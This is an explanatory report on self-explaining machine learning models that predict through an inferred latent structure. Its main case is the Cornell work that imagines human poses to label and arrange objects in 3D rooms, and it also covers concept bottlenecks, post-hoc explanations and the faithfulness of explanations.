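# Models that explain their predictions through an inferred hidden structure

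## What it means for a model to explain itself through a hidden structure

Some machine learning models first infer something that nobody observed, then use it to predict what the user wants to know. For example, a robot's 3D scan of a room might show a monitor on a desk, a flat object in front of it and no people. The flat object could be a keyboard, a tray or a closed folder. The model infers that a person would sit facing the monitor with both hands over the object, so it labels the object a keyboard. A user who asks why is shown the same scan with the seated person drawn in. Jiang, Koppula and Saxena (2013), in *Hallucinated Humans as the Hidden Context for Labeling 3D Scenes*, built a model of this kind on the hypothesis that keyboards and monitors are close together only because people type on one while watching the other. An earlier paper from the same group at Cornell University,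 *Learning Object Arrangements in 3D Scenes using Human Context* (2012), used imagined people to work out where objects should go.

The imagined person is a latent structure, which means a set of unobserved variables, organised in some way, that a model infers from its input. Niculae, Corro and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks*, define a structured representation as a discrete object made of interdependent parts, with rules about which parts may occur together. In a dependency tree, which linguists use to record the grammar of a sentence, the parts are arrows from one word to another. Every word must have exactly one parent, and the arrows may not form a loop. For the person in the room, the parts would be a posture, a position and an orientation, and one rule would be that a sitting body needs something to sit on. The hidden layers of an ordinary neural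 network also hold unobserved numbers, but Niculae and colleagues reserve the term "latent representation" for one that its designer intends to capture a specific aspect of the input.

In this report, we call a model self-explaining if it computes its prediction using the same object that it shows the user as the explanation.

### The formula and a worked example

Let x be the input (the scan), y the label to predict (keyboard or something else) and z the latent structure (the pose of the imagined person). A vertical bar means "given". The model computes

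p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) · p(z | x)

Here p(z | x) is the probability of a structure given the input, and p(y | x, z) is the probability of the label given the input and that structure. Σ_z adds up the products over every structure the model allows. The formula holds for any three variables, so it isn't enough to make a model self-explaining. The designer must also build the two factors as separate parts, an encoder that proposes structures and a predictor that uses them, and z must be something a person can look at.

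Suppose the encoder allows just two poses.

| Pose (z) | Probability before the label, p(z given x) | Probability of "keyboard" with this pose | Product | Probability once the label is "keyboard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seated | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Standing | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.78 | 1 |

The two products add up to p(keyboard) = 0.78. Bayes' rule divides each product by this total to give the last column. For the seated pose, that is 0.72 / 0.78 ≈ 0.92.

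Two numbers could now appear beside the drawing of the seated person. The 0.8 is the belief that led to the label. The 0.92 measures how well the seated pose accounts for the label afterwards, and it is also the share of the 0.78 that came through the seated pose. *Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017) makes the same distinction. Its models predict by averaging over all candidate explanations, and interpret a prediction by computing the probability of each explanation given the predicted label. The latent object is a small, simple model. In one task, a network reads a satellite image, generates weights suited to the area, and applies them to household survey data to predict poverty.

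The 0.92 assumes that the label is correct, so it cannot count as evidence for the label. If the flat object is really a tray, the same calculation gives the seated pose a probability of 0.08 / 0.22, or about 0.36, and a standing person becomes the better explanation. A user who reads "seated, 92%" next to a wrong label therefore sees a probability that the error has inflated.

Many systems avoid the choice by committing to one structure. The encoder outputs the seated pose, the predictor takes it as given, and "keyboard" gets 0.9. The probabilities before and after seeing the label are then the same, as with the deterministic encoders of Al-Shedivat and colleagues, but the system ignores the one-in-five chance that the person would stand. Designers commit to one structure partly to reduce computation. The sum above has two terms, but a ten-word sentence has 11⁹ possible dependency trees,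 about 2.4 billion, according to Niculae and colleagues. Designers have to exploit regularities in the sum, approximate it, or use a single tree.

### Bottlenecks and side channels

In the general formula the predictor receives both x and z. A designer can take x away from it:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | z) · p(z | x)

In a strict bottleneck, the input can affect the label only through the hidden structure z. Concept bottleneck models have this form, with z as a list of named properties. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) gives the example of a network that goes from an image to "whiskers" and "tail", and from those to "cat".

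Whiskers and a tail are not enough to tell a cat from a fox. A bottleneck's accuracy is limited by the information it contains, so designers often add a side channel, a path from input to prediction that bypasses the displayed structure. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) writes such a predictor as f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ĉ stands for the inferred concepts and ψ(x) for an unconstrained representation of the input, which can include anything else in the image that helps. The Cornell pose models also have a side channel, and the results in *Infinite Latent Conditional Random Fields* show why. Jiang and Saxena (2013) scored 31.38 per cent when they labelled objects from the imagined people alone, compared with 67.24 per cent from the objects' appearance alone.

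Suppose the predictor in the room example has a side channel through which it detects rows of keys in the scan, and it gives "keyboard" a probability of 0.9 whether the person sits or stands. The seated pose then has probability 0.8 both before and after the label is taken into account. The user sees the same drawing, even though the person no longer affects the label.

That is the extreme case, and how close a real model comes to it depends on training as well as design. The method in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) randomly switches off the whole side channel during training, which encourages the network to use the concepts first and the side channel only where the concepts are not enough. Users can also remove the side channel to get a prediction from the concepts alone.

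Even with a strict bottleneck, the explanation covers only the step from the hidden structure to the prediction, so a "self-explaining" model may explain less than the name suggests. The user learns that a seated person makes a keyboard likely, but not why the encoder inferred a seated person. Al-Shedivat and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the encoder can be an arbitrarily complex black box while the explanation stays simple.

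### Explanations made afterwards

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on a finished model. A common example is the heat map, or saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to the prediction. Another is LIME, a tool that makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model (usually a linear one) to those predictions. Neither helps produce the label, so the prediction would be the same without them. A strict bottleneck model, by contrast, predicts only from the pose it infers.

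Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case against relying on such procedures. She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match its model everywhere, because one that did would make the model superfluous. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user does not know which. Even when the explanation gives the same output as the model, it may do so for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending, with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. She also criticises heat maps, which show which parts of an image a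 network uses but not how it uses them. On one photograph in her paper, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. She recommends building interpretable models from the start wherever the stakes are high, and calls it a myth that this must reduce accuracy. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS with its 130-odd factors.

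Post-hoc methods have the practical advantage that they work on models that already exist. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) design self-explaining models in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, but they concede that post-hoc explanation may be the only option for a trained model. As Rudin grants, replacing the model takes domain expertise and often means solving a hard optimisation problem, and many organisations lack the analysts to do this. An imperfect explanation can also expose a gross error. Rudin mentions a medical network that had picked up the word "portable" in X-ray images, which described the equipment rather than the patient, and she allows that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this. A defender of post-hoc methods can also dispute her standard of faithfulness, the degree to which a prediction depends on what the explanation shows.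 *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing instead whether reading the explanation makes someone better at guessing the model's answers to similar questions. The output of a separate procedure could pass that test without reproducing the model's computation, and Rudin would still not call it an explanation.

Rudin's evidence on accuracy is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as age and prior arrests, where simple and complex models tend to perform similarly. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, extend the claim to image recognition and see no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Work on concept models fits this claim less well. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, removing the side channel from a model that has one can substantially degrade its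 performance. So a designer who wants a readable structure may well lose accuracy, at least when the list of concepts is incomplete, and adding a side channel is the usual way to avoid that loss.

### Where the structure gets its content

People can label the hidden structure. In the set-up that *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes, every training example has an input, a final label and a yes-or-no annotation for each concept, and the encoder learns to reproduce the annotations. Where human labels cost too much, a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text) can supply them. Either way, the content has an agreed meaning from the outset. The weakness of such pipelines, according to Niculae and colleagues, is that an encoder trained on one dataset may do badly on another, and the predictor cannot correct the encoder's errors.

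A model can also learn its structure without labels. In neural networks of this type, the encoder learns only from the error in the final prediction, which is passed back through the predictor during training. Rules about the form of z, such as requiring it to be a tree, push it towards something recognisable. The model of Jiang and colleagues learned how people relate to objects from rooms that held objects but no people. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained a network to find its own concepts for handwritten digits, then displayed each concept through the training images that activated it most. One concept seemed to correspond to diagonal strokes, like those in a 7, but a person supplied that interpretation afterwards.

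The third possibility is for the model to write the structure in ordinary language, as a chatbot does when it sets out reasoning steps before an answer. This text fits the definition of a structure because Niculae and colleagues treat a generated sentence as a sequence of choices from a vocabulary, each dependent on the choices before it, up to a final stop symbol. Readers know what the words mean, but the words may not play the corresponding part in the model's computation. If the model writes the same sentences after giving its answer, they are a post-hoc explanation.

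### Four questions about a displayed structure

Calling a model "self-explaining" does not establish that its prediction depends on the hidden structure it infers. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) examined several self-explaining networks for graph data and found limitations in both the networks and the measures of faithfulness. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compares a concept model's accuracy with that of a second classifier that receives only the displayed concept scores. For concept embedding models, which attach a richer internal code to each concept, the second classifier was up to 15.31 percentage points less accurate.

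A hidden structure may not mean what it seems to mean. Al-Shedivat and colleagues describe a failure in which the encoder works out the answer on its own and emits one fixed "explanation" for each class. In the room example, the encoder would detect the keyboard by its keys and then place a seated person as a code for "keyboard". The prediction would depend entirely on the person, even though the person would have nothing to do with sitting.

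A hidden structure may have more parts than a user can keep in mind, which raises the question of which parts help. A large room may require several imagined people, and a chain of written reasoning can run to hundreds of lines, but Rudin cites the old estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind at once.

Another question is how to show those parts so that a given reader understands them quickly and correctly. Almost anyone can recognize a seated figure in a picture of a room, but far fewer people can read a dependency tree.

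## Hidden human poses as the explanation of a room

The Cornell group's imagined human poses were much more useful for arranging objects in a room than for labelling objects already there. A user could be shown the same skeleton in both tasks, so comparing them shows how much the displayed pose contributes to a prediction.

### Why imagine anybody

Researchers were already using imagined people when the Cornell group began, and *Learning Object Arrangements in 3D Scenes using Human Context*, by Jiang, Lim and Saxena, cites two examples from 2011. Grabner, Gall and Van Gool had detected objects with the help of imaginary human poses, and Gupta, Satkin, Efros and Hebert had inferred which parts of a room people could use as workspaces. Both papers build on the idea of an affordance, the psychologist James Gibson's term for a use that an object or place offers a person. A chair affords sitting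 whatever its shape, so a program can look for places where a seated body fits instead of looking for four legs and a back. The Cornell group went further by learning how each type of object relates to a body and using those relations to place new objects.

Scene models of the time often stored relations between pairs of objects, such as "monitor on table" or "keyboard in front of monitor". Jiang's doctoral dissertation, *Hallucinated Humans* (2015), is the fullest account of the work. It extends the group's explanation of keyboards and monitors to such relations in general.

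If she is right, a model can also be smaller. The 2012 experiments used 19 types of object. A model that relates every type to every other needs 171 relations, while one that relates each type to a human body needs 19. With 100 types, the first model would need 4,950 relations and the second 100.

The drawback of this saving is that the model must infer people who do not appear in the scan. The distance between a monitor and a keyboard can be measured directly, but the number of imagined people, their positions and the objects each of them uses must all be inferred. An exact answer would require summing over every combination, which Jiang calls prohibitive in practice.

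If people explain why objects occur together, it should be possible to recover the relations between objects from the relations between objects and people. Jiang tried this. To find out where a monitor is likely to be, given a keyboard at position b, her calculation goes through the poses h from which a person could use that keyboard, and adds up how well a monitor at position a would suit each of them:

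p(monitor at a | keyboard at b) ∝ Σ_h ψ(monitor at a, h) · ψ(keyboard at b, h) · B(h)

Here ψ scores how well an object's position suits a pose, B(h) is the probability of the pose before the objects are considered, and ∝ means "proportional to". The calculation put monitors in front of and above keyboards, and pillows at the head of the bed. Jiang takes this as support for the hypothesis. The result shows that an imagined person is enough to link the objects, but a fixed point at the edge of the desk could link them equally well if each object's usual position were measured from it. The labelling results are a better test of whether objects are related in ways that don't depend on the person.

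### Six bodies and a score

The group derived its poses from recordings of four people doing everyday activities, made with Microsoft's Kinect depth camera. A clustering algorithm reduced the recordings to six typical poses: reaching, standing, leaning forward, sitting upright, sitting reclined and sitting forward. Each pose consists of the relative positions of 15 joints. The model can place a pose anywhere in the room, facing any direction, as long as the body does not pass through the furniture and something supports it. Jiang points out that without these checks, a model could explain a room with people who float in the air and like to step on every object.

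The model also needs a number for how well an object O suits a pose H. In the 2012 version this number, the potential, is a product of six terms:

Ψ(O, H) = Ψ_dist · Ψ_rel · Ψ_ori · Ψ_h · Ψ_OA · Ψ_PA

| Term | What it measures | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Distance (dist) | How far the object is from a chosen joint of the body | Log-normal, a hump with a long tail towards larger distances |
| Relative angle (rel) | Whether the object is in front of the person, to one side or behind | Von Mises, a bell curve wrapped around a circle |
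| Orientation (ori) | The difference between the directions in which object and person face | Von Mises |
| Height (h) | How far the object is above or below the body | Normal (the ordinary bell curve) |
| Object and activity (OA) | How well the object goes with the person's activity | Table of probabilities |
| Pose and activity (PA) | How well the pose goes with that activity | Table of probabilities |

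The distance term, for example, is

Ψ_dist = exp(−(ln d − μ)² / 2σ²) / (d σ √(2π))

where d is the distance, μ sets the usual distance on a logarithmic scale, and σ sets how much it varies. The angle term is

Ψ_rel = exp(κ cos(r − μ)) / (2π I₀(κ))

where r is the angle, μ is now the preferred angle, κ sets how strong the preference is, and I₀(κ) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each type of object has its own values, which the model learns. Because the terms multiply, one bad value can ruin a placement. A mouse at the right height and distance still scores almost nothing if it lies behind the sitter's back. After training, televisions had a preferred distance and a narrow range of angles, while remote controls had no such narrow range.

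The dissertation defines affordance thinly, as the probability distribution of an object's position relative to a body. The model can learn that keyboards lie close in front of a seated person, but it has no representation of fingers or typing, so a user who concludes from the drawn figure that somebody types there is adding that interpretation. The two activity terms in the earlier version came nearer to the everyday idea of use, since they tied poses and objects to reading, working, talking, writing or resting. Jiang's later version drops them and describes each affordance by eight numbers, two for each of the four remaining terms.

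### Leaving the number of people open

A small office may need one imagined person, while a large living room may need several. Jiang tried using the same number in every room. With one person per room, every object had to relate to the same body, and the learned affordances became very broad. With 20, the model overfit each room and the affordances became meaningless. Five was the best fixed number, but letting the number vary worked better.

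To let the number of people vary, the researchers used a Dirichlet process, a standard statistical method for sorting data into an unknown number of groups. The process is like repeatedly breaking a stick of length 1. The first piece is a random fraction of the stick, the next is a random fraction of what remains, and so on without end. The length of each piece is the probability that an object belongs to the corresponding person. The pieces tend to get short quickly, so 20 objects in a room usually belong to only a few people. Raising a setting called α tends to shorten the early pieces, which spreads the objects over more people.

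The program does not have to build the infinite list. It takes the objects one at a time and reassigns each to a person, with these weights:

existing person c: n_c / (N − 1 + α) · Ψ(O, H_c)

new person: (α / m) / (N − 1 + α) · Ψ(O, H_new)

N is the number of objects in the room, n_c is the number of other objects that person c already uses, and m is the number of new candidates that the program draws at random for comparison. Dividing each weight by the total gives a probability.

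Suppose a room contains five objects and the program is reassigning one of them, a mouse. Three of the other four objects belong to person 1, who stands by a shelf. The fourth, a monitor, belongs to person 2, who sits at the desk. The program draws one new candidate, and α is 1.

| Person | Popularity | Potential for the mouse | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (three objects) | 3/5 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
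| 2 (one object) | 1/5 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| New candidate | 1/5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.40 | 1 |

Person 1 is three times as popular, but person 2 suits the mouse so much better that person 2 gets the higher probability. The program then chooses at random with these probabilities, so it still assigns the mouse to person 1 three times in ten. If α were 4, the new candidate would have a probability of 0.57. In Jiang's arrangement tests, however, accuracy hardly changed for values of α between 0.1 and 10,000, so the results do not depend on a careful choice of α.

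### From imagined people to a prediction

Reassigning the objects is one step of Gibbs sampling, a method that redraws many unknown quantities one at a time while holding the others fixed. Next, the program redraws each person's pose, favouring poses that suit all the objects the person uses. In the arrangement task, it then redraws the position of each new object, favouring positions that suit its person, and starts again. In the 2012 paper's example, a monitor on a desk makes a seated figure in front of it likely, and the figure makes the edge of the desk, close to the hand, a likely place for a mouse.

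During training, the objects stay in place while the program adjusts the affordances. It begins with the same affordance for every type of object, so the first people appear at random places in the room. It then alternates between redrawing the people and refitting the affordances to them. After 100 rounds in Jiang's example, monitors and chair backs had clearly different affordances, and the people had moved to places where someone would work.

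*Infinite Latent Conditional Random Fields for Modeling Environments through Humans* (Jiang and Saxena, 2013) puts relations between objects back into the model. It uses a mixture of conditional random fields. A conditional random field is a network whose nodes are unknown quantities, such as the labels or positions of objects, and whose links are relations between them. The probability of any complete set of values is proportional to the product of the scores on the nodes and links. In Jiang and Saxena's model, some of the nodes are hidden people. "Infinite" means that the number of people and the number of kinds of link between people and objects have no fixed limit. When Jiang had the program determine how many kinds of link to use for the 19 types of object, it used 11 and described each type of object as a blend of them.

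Each network the program samples is, in Jiang and Saxena's words, "one possible explanation of the scene", and the prediction uses many of them. When arranging objects, the robot chooses the position that comes up most often in the samples. A picture of the room can show only a few of the most frequent poses, or a heat map of where people tended to be, so even an accurate picture only summarizes what the model used.

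In arrangement, the sampled person directly determines the score of each candidate position for an object, but in labelling the person's influence is indirect. In every round, Jiang's procedure matches each segment of the scan to one of the learned affordances. A flat segment might match the keyboard affordance in 70% of rounds, the book affordance in 20% and the mouse affordance in 10%. A separate classifier then chooses the label using these percentages, the segment's colour and shape, and its relations to neighbouring segments. The sampled person affects the label only through the percentages, which the other inputs can easily outweigh.

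### Results for arranging rooms

The group downloaded models of 20 rooms (six living rooms, seven kitchens and seven offices) and collected 47 objects of the 19 types. Three to five people from outside the project arranged between 10 and 30 objects in each room. A prediction's error is its distance from where these people put the object. The group trained the models on 16 rooms at a time and then had them place objects in the other four. In one version of the test, they removed only the objects of one type from the room. In the other, the room contained only furniture.

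These are the average errors in Jiang's dissertation, in metres:

| Model | Partly filled rooms | Empty rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 2.35 | 2.31 |
| Relations between objects, no people | 1.69 | 2.17 |
| People, no relations between objects | 1.48 | 1.65 |
| Full model | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| Full model, but the same number of people in every room | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| Full model, but a separate person for each object | 1.64 | 1.77 |
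| Full model, but one affordance for all types of object | 1.59 | 1.60 |

Adding people to a model of object relations reduced the error by 21% in partly filled rooms and by 30% in empty ones. The result for empty rooms is also more certain, with standard errors of 0.06 and 0.07 metres. In partly filled rooms, the full model's standard error is 0.19 metres, about half the improvement.

It makes sense that imagined people help most in a room that has furniture but no other objects. A model that relies on object relations has almost no information there, because there is no keyboard to place the first monitor behind. Its average error was only slightly better than chance. A model that imagines people can still position them using the shape of the furniture.

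Restricted versions of the model help show what the people contribute. Giving each object a separate person raised the error in empty rooms from 1.52 to 1.77 metres, so it matters that a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse can share one user. The version with a single affordance can put things where they are convenient for people, but it treats a lamp and a keyboard as if people used them in the same way. Its error in empty rooms was 1.60 metres, close to the full model's, which is more awkward for the hypothesis. Most of the improvement there seems to come from estimating where people would be, and little from how they would use a particular object. In partly filled rooms the specific affordances mattered more, and the version without them lost most of the improvement.

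The 2012 results for individual objects also complicate the group's favourite example. In rooms that already contained other objects, a simple method based on object relations had an average error of 0.56 metres for monitors and 0.61 for keyboards, compared with 0.77 and 0.76 for the method based on imagined people. If the keyboard is already on the desk, it is a better guide to the monitor's position than an imagined typist. Imagined people were more useful for objects that don't usually sit right beside a particular other object, reducing the error from 3.61 to 2.78 metres for televisions and from 1.99 to 0.94 for remote controls. In empty rooms, with no keyboard to go by, they were also the better guide to monitors.

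Most rooms have several good places for a book, and the distance measure penalises sensible choices that the volunteers happened not to make, so an average error of more than a metre does not necessarily mean poor placements. The group also had two people from outside the project judge arrangements in scans of five real offices and apartments. The 2012 paper reports average scores of 4.3 out of 5 for the combination of people and object relations, 3.7 for the group's previous method, which looked for stable and preferred placements by their geometry, and 2.7 for object relations alone. Jiang's dissertation reports 4.5 for the full 2013 model, with 94.8% of objects in places that made sense. These scores are consistent with the distance results, but they come from only two raters and five rooms. The group also demonstrated the model in a real room, where a PR2 robot in the Cornell laboratory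 put a cushion, a mouse and a mug in the places it suggested.

### Results for labelling objects

For labelling, the group used scans of 52 offices and homes, assembled from 550 camera views. Software first cut each scan into segments, often several per object, and the model had to give each segment a label such as "chair back", "keyboard" or "wall". The model trained on three quarters of the scans and labelled the rest.

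| Information used | Segments labelled correctly (%) | Macro precision (%) | Macro recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 5.88 | 5.88 | 5.88 |
| People | 31.38 | 16.33 | 15.99 |
| Appearance | 67.24 | 53.31 | 50.48 |
| Appearance and people | 68.63 | 55.69 | 52.86 |
| Appearance and object relations | 78.72 | 68.67 | 63.72 |
| Full model | 78.86 | 71.14 | 65.07 |

Precision is the share of segments the model assigns to a class that really belong to it, and recall is the share of the class's segments that the model finds. The macro figures average these over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The figures in the table come from the dissertation. For appearance and people together, Jiang and Saxena give 69.36% instead of 68.63%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

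The hidden poses alone predicted object labels far better than chance. But once the classifier had appearance and object relations, adding the poses increased the share of correct labels by 0.14 percentage points, or about one segment in 700. Macro precision rose more, by almost 2.5 points, which suggests that the poses helped mainly with less common classes. The pattern was similar for attributes such as "seating area" or "small object", where adding the poses raised the share of correct marks from 85.52% to 85.91% and macro recall from 63.07% to 69.22%.

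Imagined people can also mislead the classifier. It sometimes labelled the top of a computer case as the base of a chair. Jiang attributes this to the cases that stood on the floor, where the model could place an imagined person sitting on them.

The tiny overall gain is consistent with the hypothesis. If monitors and keyboards go together because somebody uses both, then a model that relates monitors to keyboards already has much of the information an imagined person could add. But by the same reasoning, object relations should add little to a model that already has appearance and people, and adding them improved accuracy by ten points. Relations between objects are therefore more than a by-product of the people, at least when the people are modelled this simply. Jiang accepts that the two kinds of information are partly independent. Keyboards and books, for example, tend to have a regular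 relative position even though people do not always use them together.

So the same skeleton deserves more weight as an explanation when a robot places an object than when it labels one. If the robot puts a cushion in an empty living room and shows a person sitting next to it, the person is a large part of the reason for the choice. If it labels a keyboard and shows a person typing, the person was probably a minor consideration, since the classifier would have been right about as often without any people. That is only an average, so the person may still have decided the label for one particular keyboard, but only a test that removes or changes the person could show this.

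The two raters in these experiments scored finished arrangements, and nobody judged the skeletons as explanations. For labelling, Jiang inspected the most frequent poses herself and found they made sense. In one home, some figures sat on the edge of the bed and others stood near the desk. In an office with an L-shaped desk, figures sat on the two chairs and faced the right way. This is a reasonable check on the model, but it doesn't show whether a user who saw the figures would understand the robot better or notice its mistakes sooner.

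### What became of the imagined person

Jiang's next model dealt with movement instead of still poses. It used a video of somebody handling objects to predict what would happen over the following three seconds. A full description of a moving body often has more than 30 dimensions, which makes it hard to relate to objects and activities, so the model compresses each pose into a few coordinates from which it can reconstruct the skeleton. It predicted the next step of the activity correctly in 52.1% of cases, compared with 47.0% for a version without the compression. The person is visible in this model, at least until the prediction starts, and the hidden part is the set of coordinates, which a user can't interpret until the model turns them back into a body.

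Other researchers also worked from recordings of people. Savva and colleagues at Stanford, in *PiGraphs* (2016), used depth cameras to learn which parts of the body touch or face which surfaces, then generated pictures of typical interactions. *iMapper* (2018) estimates the layout of a room and the movements of a person from the same ordinary video. Furniture often hides part of the person, and parts of the furniture are out of view, so each helps to fill in the other. *Holistic++ Scene Understanding* (2019) applies a similar idea to a single photograph, using rules about how people interact with objects and what is physically plausible. In these two methods, the person is still evidence about the furniture, because if somebody appears to be sitting, there is probably a seat. But this person is visible in the picture, so the model does not have to imagine one. Some later models that reconstruct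 a room from one image still include hidden human context.

Much of the later work reversed the problem and made the person the output. *Putting Humans in a Scene* predicts which poses a room allows, using a method that learned partly from 2D poses in television shows. *Exploring Mutual Cross-Modal Attention for Context-Aware Human Affordance Generation* (2025) generates poses that other software uses to render new people into the picture, for purposes such as augmented reality and synthetic data. In *Person-In-Situ* (2025), the user specifies the pose with a 3D body model, and the software determines which objects should hide parts of the person. None of these systems uses the person it draws to predict anything about the room.

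*InHabit* (Kister, YM and colleagues, 2026) uses large pretrained image models to add people to a 3D scan of a building. It first renders a view of one room. From this view, a vision-language model generates an activity that a person might do there. An image editor then draws people doing it, and a fitting procedure turns each drawn person into a 3D body in the scan. As in the Cornell model, the body should touch the surfaces that support it and not pass through the furniture. Automatic filters discard flawed results, such as those in which the editor also changed the room.

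The images show a much wider range of behaviour than six poses could cover. When the researchers only asked the image editor to add a person, it mostly produced people standing about, so they had the vision-language model suggest activities that suited the room and adapt general actions to it. "Reaching", for example, could become standing on a chair to change a light bulb. The collection has about 78,000 images from some 6,600 rooms. In a perceptual study, participants preferred the people in these images to those placed by two earlier methods in 78% of cases. Unlike the Cornell group, Kister and colleagues had people judge the imagined figures themselves, though on how convincing they looked rather than on what they explained.

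The human figures in *InHabit* serve as training data for other models. One of these, GRAFT, reconstructs a person and the surrounding room from an image. On PROX, a set of real recordings, GRAFT scored 0.594 at predicting where the body touches the scene after training on the InHabit data, and 0.492 after training on PROX itself (1 would be perfect). *HOIverse* (2025) also places people in artificial rooms to produce training data. It includes 14 kinds of interaction and simple rules about when each may occur, such as that a person can sit on a chair only if the room has one.

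In both cases the person is inferred from the objects. The vision-language model recognises a stove and proposes that somebody cooks, whereas the Cornell model used a possible person to help identify an object. The cook is not independent evidence that the object is a stove, since the model inferred the cook from the stove. Better pictures of people do not remove this circularity. To use such people as reasons for a label, a model would have to propose them before identifying the object, and then make the label depend on them.

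Among the recent systems, *AccioScene* (2025), which generates furnished rooms, is the closest to the original idea. It infers 3D people for a room it has designed and uses them to make the layout more functional. The imagined people affect the result, as in the Cornell arrangement task, but they are used to improve the room rather than to give a user reasons for it.

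## Whether the prediction depends on the structure shown

The Cornell classifier used imagined people to label every scan, but it would have been right about as often without them. A user who is shown an imagined person's skeleton can't tell from it whether it determined the label or hardly affected it.

### Faithful, plausible and accurate

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. If a classifier explains the label "keyboard" by showing a seated figure with its hands over the object, the explanation is plausible even if the classifier ignored the figure. A figure standing on the desk would be implausible, but faithful if the classifier used it to choose the label. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a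 prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that played no part in the prediction. They suggest that an explanation that is plausible but not faithful may be the worst case.

Faithfulness is also separate from accuracy. Jiang's model labelled a computer case as the base of a chair, probably because a person could sit on it. The sitting figure the model had inferred explained the mistake.

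Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need an explanation. They also say evaluators should not compare explanations with answers that people wrote, since this rewards a model for reasoning as people expect. Users may also do better with an explanation that is not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the maps that highlight content words and make fewer mistakes, although the highlighted words did not affect the output.

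They apply the same standard to models designed to explain themselves. Researchers treated attention weights, which set how much a network draws on each word, as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on that view.

### From "the model used it" to "this is why"

The usual argument for trusting a self-explaining model is that it computed its answer with z, so z is why it gave that answer. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

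1. The model inferred z before it produced the label.
2. The part of the model that produces the label takes z as an input.
3. A different z would have changed the label, or at least its probability.
4. The change would have come from what the user sees in z, such as the fact that the person is sitting.

By design, the model infers z and then passes it to the predictor, but the prediction may not depend on z, or may depend on something in z that the user does not see.

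A side channel can leave z with almost no influence on the prediction. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence for "keyboard" in log-odds, so that a total of s gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The object's appearance adds 2.0 and the imagined pose adds 0.2, so the probability is 0.90. Without the pose it would be 0.88. The model inferred the pose and used it, but the pose explains little about why the label is "keyboard".

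The same pose can matter more for another object:

| Object | Log-odds from appearance | Log-odds from pose | Probability with pose | Probability without pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In clear view | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Half hidden | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Strong evidence from both | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.998 | 0.95 |

For the half-hidden object, a contribution of 0.2 changes the label. When both kinds of evidence are strong, the pose contributes as much as the appearance, but removing it barely changes the probability because the appearance alone is enough. Neither an average over many objects nor the change in probability for a single object can show these differences.

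### Models that select a few words

A designer can close the side channel by giving the predictor only what the user sees. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) does this with beer reviews. One network, the selector, marks each word as selected or not, and another, the predictor, receives only the selected words and outputs the star rating. The latent structure z is a mask with a 1 for each selected word and a 0 for every other word. For a beer rated five stars for its looks, the selected words might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

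Nobody tells the selector which words to choose. The two networks learn together by minimising a cost:

cost(z) = (error in the rating)² + λ₁ · (words selected) + λ₂ · (switches between selected and unselected words)

The λ₁ term favours short selections, and the λ₂ term favours phrases over scattered words.

Training normally changes each number in a network slightly, in the direction that reduces the cost. A word is either in or out, however, so there is no slight change to make. An average review has about 145 words and so more than 10⁴³ possible selections, too many to try. Lei and colleagues therefore let the selector choose at random and train its probabilities, using what statisticians call the score-function gradient. If θ is one of the selector's settings and E means the average over random selections, then

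∂/∂θ Σ_z cost(z) · p(z | x) = Σ_z cost(z) · ∂p(z | x)/∂θ = E[cost(z) · ∂ log p(z | x)/∂θ]

The last step holds because the derivative of p equals p times the derivative of log p. This step turns a sum that is impossible to compute into an average that the program can estimate from a few samples.

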